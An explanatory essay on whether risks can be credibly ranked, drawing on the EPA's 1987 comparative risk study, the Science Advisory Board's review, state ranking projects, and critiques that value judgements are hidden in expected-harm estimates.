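# Whether dangers can be credibly ranked: agreed criteria, knowledge, and the priority of catastrophic risks

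## What a ranking of dangers needs, and why some say it cannot be had

A risk ranking orders dangers by how bad people judge them to be, to help set priorities. Governments, researchers and charitable donors all draw up such rankings, a practice also called comparative risk analysis. Konisky, in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, dates its debut as a policy tool to 1987, when the US Environmental Protection Agency published a comparison of environmental problems. The usual argument for ranking is that governments have limited money and staff and cannot tackle every problem at once, so they should tackle the biggest ones first. Arnold & Porter's *Comparative Risk Assessment in New York* (1996) calls this "a kind of triage".

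*Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?* (Jones, 1997) draws on American state and local projects to identify four steps that any comparison of risks requires: defining the problems sharply, stating the values that will serve as criteria, having experts evaluate each problem against each criterion, and combining the results into a single measure. The comparison is only as sound as these steps. Defining and evaluating the problems requires mainly knowledge, while choosing criteria and combining the results requires some agreement about what matters. An old objection to ranking is that both knowledge and agreement are lacking where the stakes are highest.

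### Terms

In technical work, risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its magnitude, which *Cultural Theory and Risk* abbreviates to R = PM. Most dangers have more than one possible outcome, so analysts add up the products. The expected harm of a danger is the sum, over all its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

A British government report of 1978, which the philosopher Ian Hacking cited in The New York Review of Books in 1982, estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an accident killing more than 1,500 people at a gas-processing site in the Thames. Accidents of that size therefore contributed at least 1.5 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 1,500), although they would kill nobody in nearly every year and a thousand times the average in the exceptional one. Expected harm is an average over possibilities, so it can be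 a very poor guide to what will happen next year.

Hansson (2005) points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that risk always involves a lack of knowledge. If engineers knew for certain that a factory was going to explode, nobody would have reason to speak of the risk of an explosion. Some large harms are almost certain, so "danger" is a better word than "risk" for the things being ranked. An immediate danger is doing harm now or is likely to within a few years. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill millions of people or seriously damage civilisation worldwide.

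An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys ways to define the term precisely. Defining it as extinction alone is inadequate for two reasons. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the extinction has to be premature. And a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a collapse from which advanced civilisation never recovers, could be about as bad. Greaves comes close to defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She deliberately leaves "large" vague, but mentions 90 per cent and thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

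A definition like that contains a judgement about value. On the total view in population ethics, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so early extinction would be an enormous loss. Greaves finds it less clear how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view, where, roughly, how bad an outcome is depends on how bad it is for particular people. Some writers hold that early extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other species. People who agree completely on what would happen can therefore still disagree about how bad a danger is.

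A criterion is a respect in which people compare dangers, such as deaths, fairness, reversibility or loss to future people. The US state of Vermont began ranking its environmental problems in 1989, and its volunteer advisory committee used seven criteria for quality of life alone. Richard Minard, who directed the project, listed them in *Resources* magazine in 1996 as aesthetics, future generations, sense of community, recreation, peace of mind, fairness and economic well-being. A weight is how much one criterion counts relative to another when somebody combines the scores. To set weights, participants have to settle questions that more data would not answer. Jones's examples include whether intense local damage is worse than milder damage over a wider area, and whether lost tourist income is worse than lost jobs among people who live off natural resources.

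### The objection in premises

Written out, the objection runs like this:

1. A credible ranking of dangers requires knowledge of those dangers.
2. It also requires agreed criteria for what makes one danger worse than another.
3. For many dangers, and above all for the rarest and largest, people lack the knowledge, or the agreement, or both.
4. Therefore no ranking that includes those dangers is credible.

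In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that nobody can precisely calculate the total risk they face, because some dangers are unknown and no single person can know all the others. They also sorted problems of risk by whether knowledge is certain and whether consent is complete. When both are true, the problem is technical and calculation solves it. If people agree on what they want but lack information, the solution is research. If they have the information but disagree, the solution is discussion or coercion. For problems where knowledge is uncertain and consent is contested, Douglas and Wildavsky put a question mark in place of a solution.

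They thought people must still choose, acting as if they knew the risks, and their book is about how a society comes to guard against some dangers and neglect others. Minard writes in *A focus on risk* that officials set priorities every day, too often with little information and without choosing their criteria carefully. An official who refuses to rank dangers still has priorities but has not examined them. That is a good reason to rank openly, but it does not answer the objection, because a ranking that nobody can avoid making may still deserve very little trust.

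Premises 1 and 2 leave open how much knowledge and agreement a ranking needs. Putting two dangers in order requires far less than knowing their exact sizes. If one kills between 10,000 and 50,000 people a year and the other between 200,000 and a million, the second is deadlier despite a fivefold uncertainty about each. Similarly, people who weigh deaths and fairness differently can still agree that one danger is worse if it is worse in both respects. This is the idea behind a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of dangers and leaves others unordered. So premise 3 has to mean that knowledge and agreement fall short of what the particular comparison requires, and a defender of the objection has to show this for each pair.

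### What people may fail to know, and what "credible" can mean

Different kinds of ignorance weaken a ranking of dangers in different ways. One kind is not knowing that a danger exists. New technologies remove old risks and create new ones, as Hacking observed in The New York Review of Books, so any list of dangers is liable to be incomplete. An omission doesn't change the order of the dangers already listed, but it undermines the claim that the top one is the worst.

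People may instead know of a danger but not how large it is, because they cannot estimate its probability or its harm. Analysts can count frequent harms from records, but for an event that has never happened they have to rely on models, analogies and judgement. Data can be missing even for ordinary local problems. Minard reports that the technical groups in Vermont found "huge data gaps" and filled them with professional judgement.

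Ranking dangers also raises the separate question of tractability, which is how much of a danger a given extra effort would remove. Risk rankings commonly leave this out, so people could follow a ranking that is right about which dangers exist and how large they are, and still spend money where it achieves nothing. In the projects that Jones describes, participants put off questions of feasibility and cost to a second, less rigorous phase, and they usually gave up on setting priorities before they had finished. Minard warned readers of *Resources* not to mistake a risk ranking for a priority ranking, which he thought was a serious error for anyone drawing up a budget.

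A ranking of dangers can be credible in three senses. It can be accurate, meaning that it puts the dangers in their actual order on the stated criteria. It can be legitimate, meaning that the people who have to live with it have good reason to accept how its makers arrived at it and the values they used. Or it can be stable, meaning that the order stays the same under reasonable changes of assumption.

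A ranking can have one of these virtues and lack another. In Vermont, people who answered an informal survey worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon. After a year of study, the advisory committee put indoor air pollution and radon among the state's highest risks and drinking water somewhere in the middle. Minard adds that the state's budget followed the survey far more closely than the committee's ranking. If the committee was right on the facts, its ranking was the more accurate one, but most Vermonters had still not accepted it. More science does not reliably close that kind of gap. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, note that many members of the public had become more worried about risk even though dozens of scientific disciplines and billions of dollars had gone into risk assessment.

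Stability is hard even to check. Most American projects ranked environmental problems by their risk to human health, among other things, but Konisky, in *Comparative Risk Projects*, found that differences in the projects' designs complicate any comparison of which problems ranked highest. Two lists may differ because the places differ or because the methods do.

Lack of knowledge threatens a ranking's accuracy. Lack of agreement does not obviously do so, since a list of causes of death ordered by toll can be accurate whether or not anyone thinks deaths are all that matters, but it does threaten the ranking's legitimacy. The US National Academies, in *Understanding Risk* (1996), observe that participants in decisions about risk often see the decision itself differently, and that a description of the risk from one perspective will be inadequate for people who hold another. Lack of knowledge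 and lack of agreement both threaten stability, because the assumptions that might reasonably change include estimates of fact as well as weights.

### Three dangers and several orders

An invented example shows both problems. Danger A kills 50,000 people every year for certain. Danger B has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 20 million. Danger C has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 8 billion, roughly everyone alive. Suppose first that these figures are exactly right, so that only the criterion is in dispute. The last column adds to C's toll 100 billion future people who would never live if C occurred.

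| Danger | Most likely toll next year | Expected deaths per year | Expected loss per year, including future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| B | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| C | 0 | 80,000 | 1,080,000 |

A ranks first by most likely toll, B by expected deaths, and C if future lives count as losses. These rankings differ even though they rest on the same facts and correct arithmetic. The ranking can also depend on the period considered. Over a century, if each year's chance is independent of the last, B has about a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once and killing 20 million people, while A would kill 5 million. Someone who ranks dangers by their most likely toll would therefore put A first for next year's budget and B first for a hundred-year plan.

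Future people can also be given partial weight. If each future life counts for a fraction w of a present one, C's expected loss is (8 billion + w × 100 billion) ÷ 100,000, which exceeds B's 200,000 when w is greater than 0.12. A person who gives a future life an eighth of the weight of a present one therefore has to put C first, so two people with fairly similar values can still disagree about which danger ranks highest.

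Suppose instead that everyone agrees to count expected deaths among people alive today, but the probability of C is uncertain. If the true probability is ten times lower than the estimate of 1 in 100,000, C accounts for 8,000 expected deaths a year and ranks last, and if it is ten times higher, C accounts for 800,000 and ranks first. Much smaller errors would also change the ranking, because C overtakes B if its probability exceeds 1 in 40,000 and drops below A if its probability is under 1 in 160,000. The estimate therefore has to be right to within a factor of about two for C to stay in the middle.

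The two kinds of problem also interact. If future lives are counted in full, C ranks above B as long as C's probability is above 1 in 540,000. C therefore keeps its lead if its probability has been overestimated fivefold, but not tenfold. At one in a million, its expected loss is 108,000, and B ranks first again. The order of A and B on expected deaths is more robust, because it holds unless B's probability has been overestimated more than fourfold. Even in this case, the objection affects some comparisons much more than others.

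There are five responses to the objection. Defenders of expected harm hold that even rough estimates rank dangers better than habit or public alarm does. Their critics, who accept much of the objection, reply that the numbers in such rankings hide value judgments. Advocates of structured deliberation believe that people can agree on criteria if they have good information and a careful procedure. Some argue that the largest catastrophes come first on most criteria, so there is no need to settle which criterion is right. Others would rank actions instead of dangers, by how much harm each would prevent for a given effort. These groups disagree about how well anyone can know the size of a catastrophe that has never happened, and about whether a ranking can be credible when people disagree about what makes one danger worse than another.

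## The case for ranking dangers by expected harm

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the main trial of ranking dangers by rough estimates of expected harm. About 75 managers and experts there compared 31 environmental problems and published the results as *Unfinished Business* (1987).

*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes how the agency had set priorities until then. Morgenstern directed the agency's Office of Policy Analysis, which published the study, so he had a stake in the new method. In theory, he writes, an agency would rank its options by benefit and fund them in that order until the money ran out. In practice, the EPA could not meet all the goals of the nine major statutes it administered, and Congress had not told it which to drop. Officials argued over small increases and cuts, left the much larger base of each programme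 alone, and rarely compared one programme with another. Years of monitoring data also helped justify more spending on established programmes, while anyone who wanted to tackle a newly noticed problem had little evidence to support their case.

An agency that waits for good data before it acts will keep favouring the dangers it already studies. This weakens the case for postponing ranking until knowledge improves, because the delay itself favours some dangers over others.

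### Thirty-one problems and four kinds of risk

The organisers first divided the field into 31 problems, such as toxic air pollutants, abandoned hazardous waste sites, pesticide residues on food and workers' exposure to chemicals. The divisions mostly followed existing programmes and laws, because the organisers wanted units that matched the decisions managers make about programmes. But they also included indoor air pollution, over which the EPA had no clear legal authority.

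They then separated four kinds of risk: cancer, other harm to health, harm to ecosystems, and "welfare effects" such as damage to materials and poorer visibility. A separate work group studied each kind for about nine months. The groups collected existing data on pollutants, exposures and effects, and used their own judgement to fill the gaps, which were larger than the organisers had expected. Standard methods existed for cancer and welfare effects, but the other two groups had to improvise.

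The groups did not consider how easily anyone could reduce a risk, the benefits of the activity that caused it, or whether people took the risk voluntarily and thought it fair. They also looked only at the risk that remained under existing controls, so their rankings could suggest where the EPA should do more but not where it could safely do less. Industrial water pollution, for instance, may have looked small only because the agency had put so much effort into controlling it.

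The study produced a separate ranking for each of four kinds of risk and did not combine them. Nobody decided whether cancer mattered more than ecological damage or tried to add up a problem's risks across the four kinds. Morgenstern explains that the agency had no agreed units for health or ecological quality, and no way to convert one into the other. He says the EPA did not know whether people cared more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or about more gastroenteritis today, and that measuring both risks exactly would not have settled the question. On this point, the people who ran the study agreed with the objection that they lacked the criteria for an overall ranking.

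They would not have needed weights if one problem had come top on all four lists, but none did. None ranked relatively low on all four either. The closest to a clear result was a group of problems that ranked high on three lists or at least medium on all four: depletion of the ozone layer, pesticide residues on food, other pesticide risks, and the common outdoor pollutants, such as soot and sulphur oxides, that American law calls criteria air pollutants.

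### How the cancer group reached its order

The cancer group had the best data of the four, so its report gives the method its fairest test. The group started from risk assessments that EPA staff had already made for particular regulations. The arithmetic behind such an assessment is simple:

expected cases over a lifetime = risk per unit of exposure × average exposure × number of people exposed

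For benzene in air, the group's report lists a lifetime cancer risk of 8.3 in a million for each microgram per cubic metre. If ten million people breathed ten micrograms all their lives, the formula would give 830 cases, or about 12 a year over a 70-year lifespan. (The exposure here is invented.)

The group summarised its information on each problem in data sheets and met to discuss them. It sorted the problems into five categories by consensus, ranked them within each category, then circulated and revised the results. It left two problems unranked to avoid counting the same cancers twice, and placed three, including global warming, in a bottom category for problems with no identified cancer risk. The top eight problems show how far the order departed from the estimates.

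| Rank | Problem | Estimated effect in the US | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | Workers' exposure to chemicals | About 250 cancers a year | Four substances, out of more than 20,000 |
| 1 (tied) | Indoor radon | 5,000–20,000 lung cancers a year | Radon and its decay products |
| 3 | Pesticide residues on food | About 6,000 cancers a year | Extrapolation from seven substances to 200 |
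| 4 (tied) | Other indoor air pollutants | 3,500–6,500 cancers a year | Mostly tobacco smoke |
| 4 (tied) | Consumers' exposure to chemicals | 100–135 cancers a year | Four substances, out of about 10,000 |
| 6 | Toxic outdoor air pollutants | About 2,000 cancers a year | 20 substances or groups of substances |
| 7 | Ozone depletion | 10,000 extra deaths a year by 2100 | Projection |
| 8 | Inactive hazardous waste sites | Just over 1,000 cancers a year | Extrapolation from 35 sites to about 25,000 |

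Workers' exposure to chemicals shares first place, although its estimate is a quarter of the one for waste sites. The group reasoned that workers might meet thousands of substances that nobody had assessed. That is sensible, but it means that judgement about the unassessed substances put the problem at the top. The group raised the rank of this present danger because of what was unknown, but did the opposite with ozone depletion, a future danger. It wrote that ozone depletion would rank higher if the projections were correct, and kept it in the second category because estimates of future risk were so uncertain. Uncertainty alone is no reason to mark down an expected harm, since the true figure may be higher or lower than the estimate.

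Another problem with using the estimates to measure expected harm was that EPA scientists had designed their potency figures as plausible upper limits. The true risk was unlikely to exceed them and might be much lower. That caution makes sense in a safety standard, but a ranking needs best estimates, or at least the same degree of caution throughout. The group could not ensure even equal caution, because its radon estimates came from studies of people, while most of its chemical estimates came from tests on animals.

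The rankings also depended on how the group defined each problem. Criteria air pollutants ranked 22nd because the group counted their carcinogenic components under toxic air pollutants. Drinking water ranked below inactive waste sites, although most of the risk from those sites came from drinking contaminated groundwater. The drinking-water estimate covered contaminants that inspectors had found in public supplies, while the waste-site estimate was an extrapolation.

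The group admitted most of this, writing that its ranking "cannot be defended purely on scientific grounds" and that different members might have reached somewhat different conclusions, though it did not expect dramatic changes. Several members disliked numbering the problems at all, because they might be unable to distinguish between two or three problems ranked next to each other. The wide gaps are more believable. Even the lowest estimate for radon is nearly five times the estimate for waste sites, so the order would reverse only if the waste-site figure were far too low or the radon figure far too high.

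### Where the experts and the public parted

When the four groups had finished, the agency compared their rankings with its own programmes and with national opinion polls. Morgenstern reports the pattern for these problems, among others:

| Problem | Experts' ranking | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health, low for ecology and welfare | Low | Low |
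| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
| Consumer products | High for health, low for ecology and welfare | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health, low for ecology and welfare | Low | Medium |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

The agency's effort followed public opinion more closely than the experts' estimates. Morgenstern accepted that some mismatches might be justified, since some risks were low because the EPA was working to keep them low. But the risks from hazardous and solid waste looked low even where no great effort had gone into controlling them. He suspected that the agency should shift resources towards neglected high risks, because he assumed that the first steps against any problem, such as research and public education, are usually the most cost-effective. He acknowledged that nobody had done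 the analysis to support this.

The experts had agreed to ignore whether a risk was voluntary or fair. A member of the public could believe that radon kills more people than waste sites do and still object more to the waste because a company put it there, so the polls don't show that the public had its facts wrong. The legal scholar Donald Hornstein later attacked comparative risk as a whole for hiding value judgments.

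### The Science Advisory Board's second look

In 1989 the new head of the EPA, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the study. The board set up a committee of 39 scientists and other experts from universities, state government, industry and public interest groups. Its report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), praised the EPA for comparing its problems but criticised how it had done so. The list of 31 problems mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and the people exposed, and most of the problems were too broad to rank with confidence. The EPA had missed the loss of habitats and genetic diversity because it followed its existing programmes. The health subcommittee doubted that anyone could yet rank health risks accurately, because data on exposure and long-term toxicity were limited.

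The board nevertheless made ten recommendations. The first was that the EPA aim its efforts at the greatest opportunities to reduce risk, which shifts the focus from the size of a danger to what an agency can do about it. The board also wanted the EPA to build priorities based on risk into its strategic plans and budget, and to give ecological risk as much weight as risk to human health. To improve later comparisons, it called for better data and methods, and for better ways to value natural resources and long-term effects. The other recommendations were to use more tools, such as market incentives and information; to favor preventing pollution over cleaning it up; to bring environmental concerns into other areas of policy; and to improve public understanding and train more specialists.

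The board acknowledged that better science would not settle whether risks to the old are more or less serious than risks to infants, and it thought that values always would, and should, influence the ranking. It also objected to two standard economic methods. It argued that discounting, which gives a future benefit less weight than the same benefit today, led to the depletion of irreplaceable resources. It also argued that asking what people would pay to protect nature missed the importance of things few people care about, such as plankton and fungi.

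The ecology subcommittee sorted the problems into three groups. It put habitat destruction, species extinction, ozone depletion and climate change in the highest group, and oil spills and groundwater pollution in the lowest. The health subcommittee only named the four problems with the firmest evidence of high risk: outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water. The committee did not give any of the problems numbered ranks.

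The board justified the ecological grouping by scale and duration, arguing that a problem that covers the globe and lasts for generations should rank relatively high even if the data are incomplete. The ecology subcommittee expected its top four problems to stay at the top as data improved, because all four were regional or global in scale and very slow to reverse. The cancer group had ranked ozone depletion lower because its future was uncertain, whereas the board treated long duration as a reason to rank a problem higher.

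The board compared early action to an insurance premium, because waiting may cost more than acting unnecessarily. Suppose that acting now costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the danger is real, and that p is the probability that it is. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p × L > C, that is, when p > C ÷ L

If the loss is a thousand times the cost, p only has to exceed one in a thousand. The argument suits large and poorly understood dangers because it does not require an exact value for p, only grounds for thinking that p is above the threshold. Without that requirement, anyone could justify spending on any danger by imagining a large enough loss. If several dangers pass the test, it does not determine which of them should come first.

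Reilly used the publication to start a national debate. The EPA Journal (1991) devoted an issue to the debate, in which the editor asked whether priorities should be based on comparative risk and whether anyone knew enough to set them that way.

### Agreement among thirty-nine rankings

By then states and cities had begun to make their own rankings. Konisky compared 39 rankings of environmental risks to human health: two national, ten from the EPA's regional offices, 20 from states, two from territories and five from local projects. Both national rankings came from *Unfinished Business*, which had ranked cancer and other health risks separately.

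No two projects had used exactly the same list of problems, so he merged their entries into broad categories such as indoor air pollution. He then converted every ranking to high, medium or low, dividing numbered lists into thirds. When a category combined entries with different ratings, he tried two rules, giving it either the highest rating or the average. Arizona had rated radon and tobacco smoke high and asbestos low, so its indoor air pollution came out high by the first rule and medium by the second. Finally, he counted how often each category rated high and calculated its average score across the projects that had ranked it.

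Indoor air pollution came first on every version of these two measures. It rated high in 29 of the 39 rankings under the "highest" rule and 27 under the "average" rule. Hazardous waste appeared in 32 rankings but rated high in only three. These results fit the EPA's 1987 rankings, which rated indoor air pollution high for health and hazardous waste sites medium or low.

Other results depended on the method. Outdoor air pollution rated high in 20 rankings by one rule and 13 by the other, and on average score it fell from second place to fourth. Lead came third or better on both measures, but only 17 projects had listed it. Ozone depletion, the most global problem on Konisky's consolidated list, appeared in 18 rankings and rated high in seven. A project might omit a problem because it posed little risk or because it lay outside the organisers' responsibilities, so omissions are hard to interpret.

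Merging categories can also create false disagreements. After Konisky's conversion, pesticides rate high in the EPA's north-western region and low in Arizona, but the region had ranked pesticides in general, while Arizona had ranked farmworkers' exposure to them. Konisky notes that John Graham and James Hammitt, in a 1996 essay on refining the method, concluded that there is no right way to group and list risks. The Science Advisory Board had proposed ranking specific toxic agents, or definable mixtures, by people's total exposure to them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later developed their own method, which also gave ordinary citizens a structured role in the ranking.

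The agreement on indoor air is evidence that the result did not depend on who sat on one panel, a possibility that had worried the EPA's cancer group. Vermont's advisory committee, which was not a panel of experts, also put indoor air first. But the panels were far from independent. EPA staff made 12 of the 39 rankings, many later projects took *Unfinished Business* as their model, and a guidebook the EPA published in 1993 became a common starting point.

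A little statistics shows why this matters. Suppose n panels each estimate the size of a danger, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two panels have a correlation of r. The typical error of their average, as a fraction of one panel's error, is then

√(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If the errors of 39 panels are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging cuts the error to 16 per cent of a single panel's. If r is 0.5, the error is still 72 per cent, and a thousand more panels would barely reduce it. Panels that rely on the same toxicity tests share the errors in those tests, however many of them agree. Konisky infers only that panels which rank a problem alike perceive it similarly. The agreement is therefore better evidence that the result is stable than that it is accurate. It also concerns only health, and combining health, ecosystems and quality of life into one list proved difficult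 for the projects that tried it.

### The ranking already in force

The central argument for all this work starts from Minard's observation that officials set priorities every day. In steps, it runs:

1. An agency with a limited budget has to divide it among dangers.
2. If nobody compares the dangers, then old laws, habit and publicity will decide who gets what.
3. Those influences follow actual harm less closely than informed estimates do.
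4. So the agency should rank dangers by estimated harm and let the ranking guide its budget.

The EPA before 1987 fits the first two steps well. The third step gives the argument its force because a critic now has to show more than that the experts know little. The critic has to show that their ranking is a worse guide than the existing priorities, which nobody had based on a comparison of harms.

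The third step can still fail, because estimates may be wrong in the same direction and numbers can draw attention away from whatever hasn't been quantified. Morgenstern mentions observers who thought that the EPA, as it got better at calculating cancer risks, paid too little attention to ecological quality, which it could not quantify. An agency may also spend more on the smaller of two dangers because it is easier to reduce or would grow if spending stopped, so a budget is not quite a hidden ranking of dangers. Unequal spending does show that someone has made choices, and it is fair to demand that they explain them.

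The fourth step goes further than the argument supports. To decide whether to move money from waste sites to radon, officials have to compare those two problems and what the money would achieve in each. They don't need to know where oil spills rank. The cancer group's numbered list of 26 problems implies an order for 325 pairs, and the group warned readers not to rely on the close ones. The argument justifies giving explicit reasons for each choice and a partial ranking where the gaps are wide, but not a complete list. The Science Advisory Board accepted the argument but sorted problems only into broad groups.

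The argument also applies to catastrophic risks. A government that spends nothing on a danger because nobody can estimate its probability is treating that danger as negligible, and it should give a reason for doing so. But the third step is harder to establish for these risks. The case for ranking radon above waste sites rested on deaths that researchers could study, whereas the case for ranking climate change at the top in 1990 rested largely on its extent and duration, and on a judgement about how much those should count.

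Even a good ranking can replace the existing one only if somebody acts on it. *Unfinished Business* did not immediately lead the EPA to reallocate its resources, according to Konisky, and in 1990 the Science Advisory Board still found little correlation between the agency's spending and the relative risks. The Board proposed small but steady shifts in spending, with guidance to programme offices at the start of each budget cycle. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, noted that the EPA drew its authority from about a dozen statutes with different standards, which left it little freedom to set priorities by risk across the whole agency. Any large shift of money therefore needed Congress, whose laws tended to follow public concern. LSU Law describes *Unfinished Business* as having become "a cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections, although it contained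 no estimates of the costs or benefits of any measure.

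## The case that rankings conceal choices of value

Donald Hornstein set out the critics' case in 1992, in a Columbia Law Review article subtitled "A Normative Critique of Comparative Risk Analysis". In what he called the "hard" version of the method, analysts put a monetary value on every cost and benefit and choose the policy with the largest net benefit. In the "soft" version, officials treat a comparison of risks as one guide among several, because some important values are hard to quantify. The EPA's 1987 study was soft, since it produced four separate lists and put no monetary value on the risks. But a soft ranking can still mislead readers who don't notice the choices behind it.

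### What expected harm leaves out

According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, all the major kinds of technological risk analysis use the same formula, probability times harm. This formula ignores who suffers the harm. Suppose two factories each cause ten expected deaths a year, one among its own well-paid staff and the other among neighbours who never wanted it there. The two factories rank equally on expected deaths. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), counts Hornstein among the critics who fear that policies based on risk will overlook this kind of difference. Waisman (2026), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, raises a similar concern about cost-benefit analysis, in which American regulators use the "value of a statistical life" to price the deaths that a rule would prevent. People who breathe a factory's pollution may gain nothing from the factory, and Waisman considers this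 feature of environmental risks underexplored.

*Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter of the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, cites a dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, as one example. Chester was a declining industrial city of about 40,000 people, most of them African Americans on low incomes, and it already had two oil refineries, a rubbish incinerator and several toxic waste sites. When a company wanted to add a plant for cleaning contaminated soil, the state's environmental agency proposed to estimate the extra risk from that plant alone. Community representatives objected that the city already bore more than its share. A new plant may add very little risk and still be unfair to the people who live beside it. The EPA's regional office eventually agreed to study all the pollution in Chester together.

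Estimates of harm also leave out rights. Opponents of adding fluoride to public water dispute the evidence that it is safe, but they also object to a policy that takes away individual choice, and better data on bone fractures would not answer that objection.

Hornstein (1993), in *Lessons from federal pesticide regulation*, rejects the choice between "scientific risk assessments" and "mere politics" and proposes a "cause-oriented approach" that would create incentives for more sustainable farming. Analysts could rank every pesticide by the cancers it causes without asking why farms depend on pesticides. If one cause lies behind many small dangers, each danger may rank low even though the cause does a great deal of harm.

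Analysts can include some of these considerations openly. Two Swiss analysts developed a method that gives extra value to reducing risks that are involuntary, poorly understood, potentially catastrophic or hard to control. Planners have used it for ammunition depots and for a high-speed railway in Germany. Suppose one danger kills 1,000 people a year who chose to run the risk, and another kills 300 who did not. The second ranks higher if an involuntary death counts more than about 3.3 times as much as a voluntary one. If analysts publish that threshold, readers can apply their own views about consent.

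Rights are harder to include. Someone who thinks the government must never expose people to a chemical without their consent will not accept any value of v. But they can still agree that one exposure does more damage than another, and treat the right as a limit on what the government may do about it.

### Choices made before any number appears

The National Academies argue that judgements enter at every step of a risk assessment, starting with the definition of the problem. In the 1970s, analysts compared coal and nuclear power as ways to meet America's need for electricity, but they did not consider slower growth in demand. Such a comparison may correctly identify the safer power station even if the safest policy was not among the options compared.

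Next, someone decides which harms to count. In 1987, two men looking for scrap metal in Brazil opened a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died, so the accident was minor if only deaths are counted. But 50 people needed treatment for contamination, the clean-up cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of the state's farm produce fell by half.

Even after analysts have decided to count only deaths, they have to choose a measure. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal mined in the United States fell sharply, while deaths per employee rose slightly. The two measures are linked by output:

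deaths per employee = deaths per ton × tons per employee

If deaths per ton of coal halve while each miner's output more than doubles, mining becomes less dangerous per ton but more dangerous for each miner. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal might prefer to measure deaths per ton, while a union leader might prefer deaths per miner. Counting lost years of life instead of deaths gives more weight to the young, but counting every death equally is also a value judgement.

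Ranking dangers also requires choosing how much weight to give harms in the distant future. Economists often discount them, and at 5 per cent a year, 1,000 deaths a century from now count for about as much as eight today. The nuclear waste repository planned for Yucca Mountain in Nevada could harm people thousands of years from now, and nearly any constant discount rate would give those harms almost no weight.

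Finally, the analysts have to describe the result. After the Chernobyl accident, American analysts used a standard model to predict about 50,000 extra cancer deaths. The Soviet government used the same model but reported an increase in deaths of about 0.25 per cent among the millions of people exposed. Both descriptions were accurate, but the first made the accident sound much worse.

The chapter's examples include factual mistakes as well as choices of value. After Chernobyl, British scientists assured sheep farmers in Cumbria that their lambs would be contaminated for only a few weeks. They had assumed the soil would trap the caesium, as the clay soils of southern England do, but Cumbria's acidic soils did not. Someone with local knowledge could have corrected that assumption, but more knowledge would not settle whether an old person's death should count as much as a child's. Critics who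 call both kinds of example "judgements" make rankings look more dependent on values than they are.

Analysts can often deal with a choice of measure by reporting both figures and settling for a partial ranking where the two conflict.

### How grouping changes the order

The order of a ranking can depend on how dangers are grouped, even when every estimate stays the same. Imagine a country in which air pollution kills 50,000 people a year, road crashes 12,000, falls 9,000 and drowning 4,000, so air pollution ranks first. Now suppose the list instead has separate entries for ten sources of air pollution, such as car exhaust, wood stoves and power stations, each of which kills 5,000. Road crashes now rank first and falls second, and the ten sources tie for third. In general, if a danger that kills H people is split into n equal parts, each part ranks below a rival that kills K people once n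 is greater than H ÷ K. Here H ÷ K is about 4.2, so splitting air pollution into five equal parts is enough to put road crashes first.

How analysts group dangers affects who has to act. The National Academies ask whether analysts should assess narrow classes of chemicals, such as dioxins, or all the thousands of compounds that contain carbon and chlorine. Under the broad definition, the problem is chlorine itself rather than a few contaminants, a difference that matters a great deal to the chemical industry and to people who want to prevent pollution at its source. Toxicologists can report which compounds behave alike, but that does not fully settle which ones belong together for policy purposes.

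Grouping doesn't change the totals, though. Anyone with the ten figures can add them up to get the 50,000, so the problem comes mainly from publishing ranks without the quantities behind them. This reply is weaker when a panel has only rated dangers as high, medium or low, because nobody can add ten "lows" together. Some groupings also suit a decision better than others. If one clean-air law would reduce all ten kinds of pollution, it makes sense to list them as one danger, but if each needs its own programme, ten entries are more useful.

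### Do experts and the public disagree about facts?

In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) divides risk assessment into three stages: identifying a hazard, estimating the harm, and evaluating whether the danger is acceptable. She argues that value judgements enter all three, including the estimates, which some engineers regard as free of values.

Shrader-Frechette also criticises the usual contrast between "actual risk", which experts measure, and "perceived risk", which worries the public. Experts usually define actual risk as the average annual probability of death. Because that definition leaves out injury, consent and fairness, she considers both kinds of risk partly subjective. She believes many disputes between experts and the public are ethical, and that analysts should help to mediate them instead of correcting the public's supposed mistakes.

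Official spending on safety suggests how large an unstated choice of value can be. Shrader-Frechette cites a complaint among risk assessors that American safety rules implied spending $30,000 to save a car passenger's life and $5 million to save a steelworker's. The steelworker may have less choice about the danger, but that difference would have to justify spending more than 160 times as much. Regulators would have to defend such a ratio if they stated it openly.

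Shrader-Frechette rejects the position that any view of risk is as good as another, which she attributes to Douglas and Wildavsky, as firmly as she rejects the belief that science alone can evaluate a danger. She accepts that ignorance of science is widespread. Her own position, "scientific proceduralism", is that evaluations of risk can be rational and objective even though no value-free rule covers every case.

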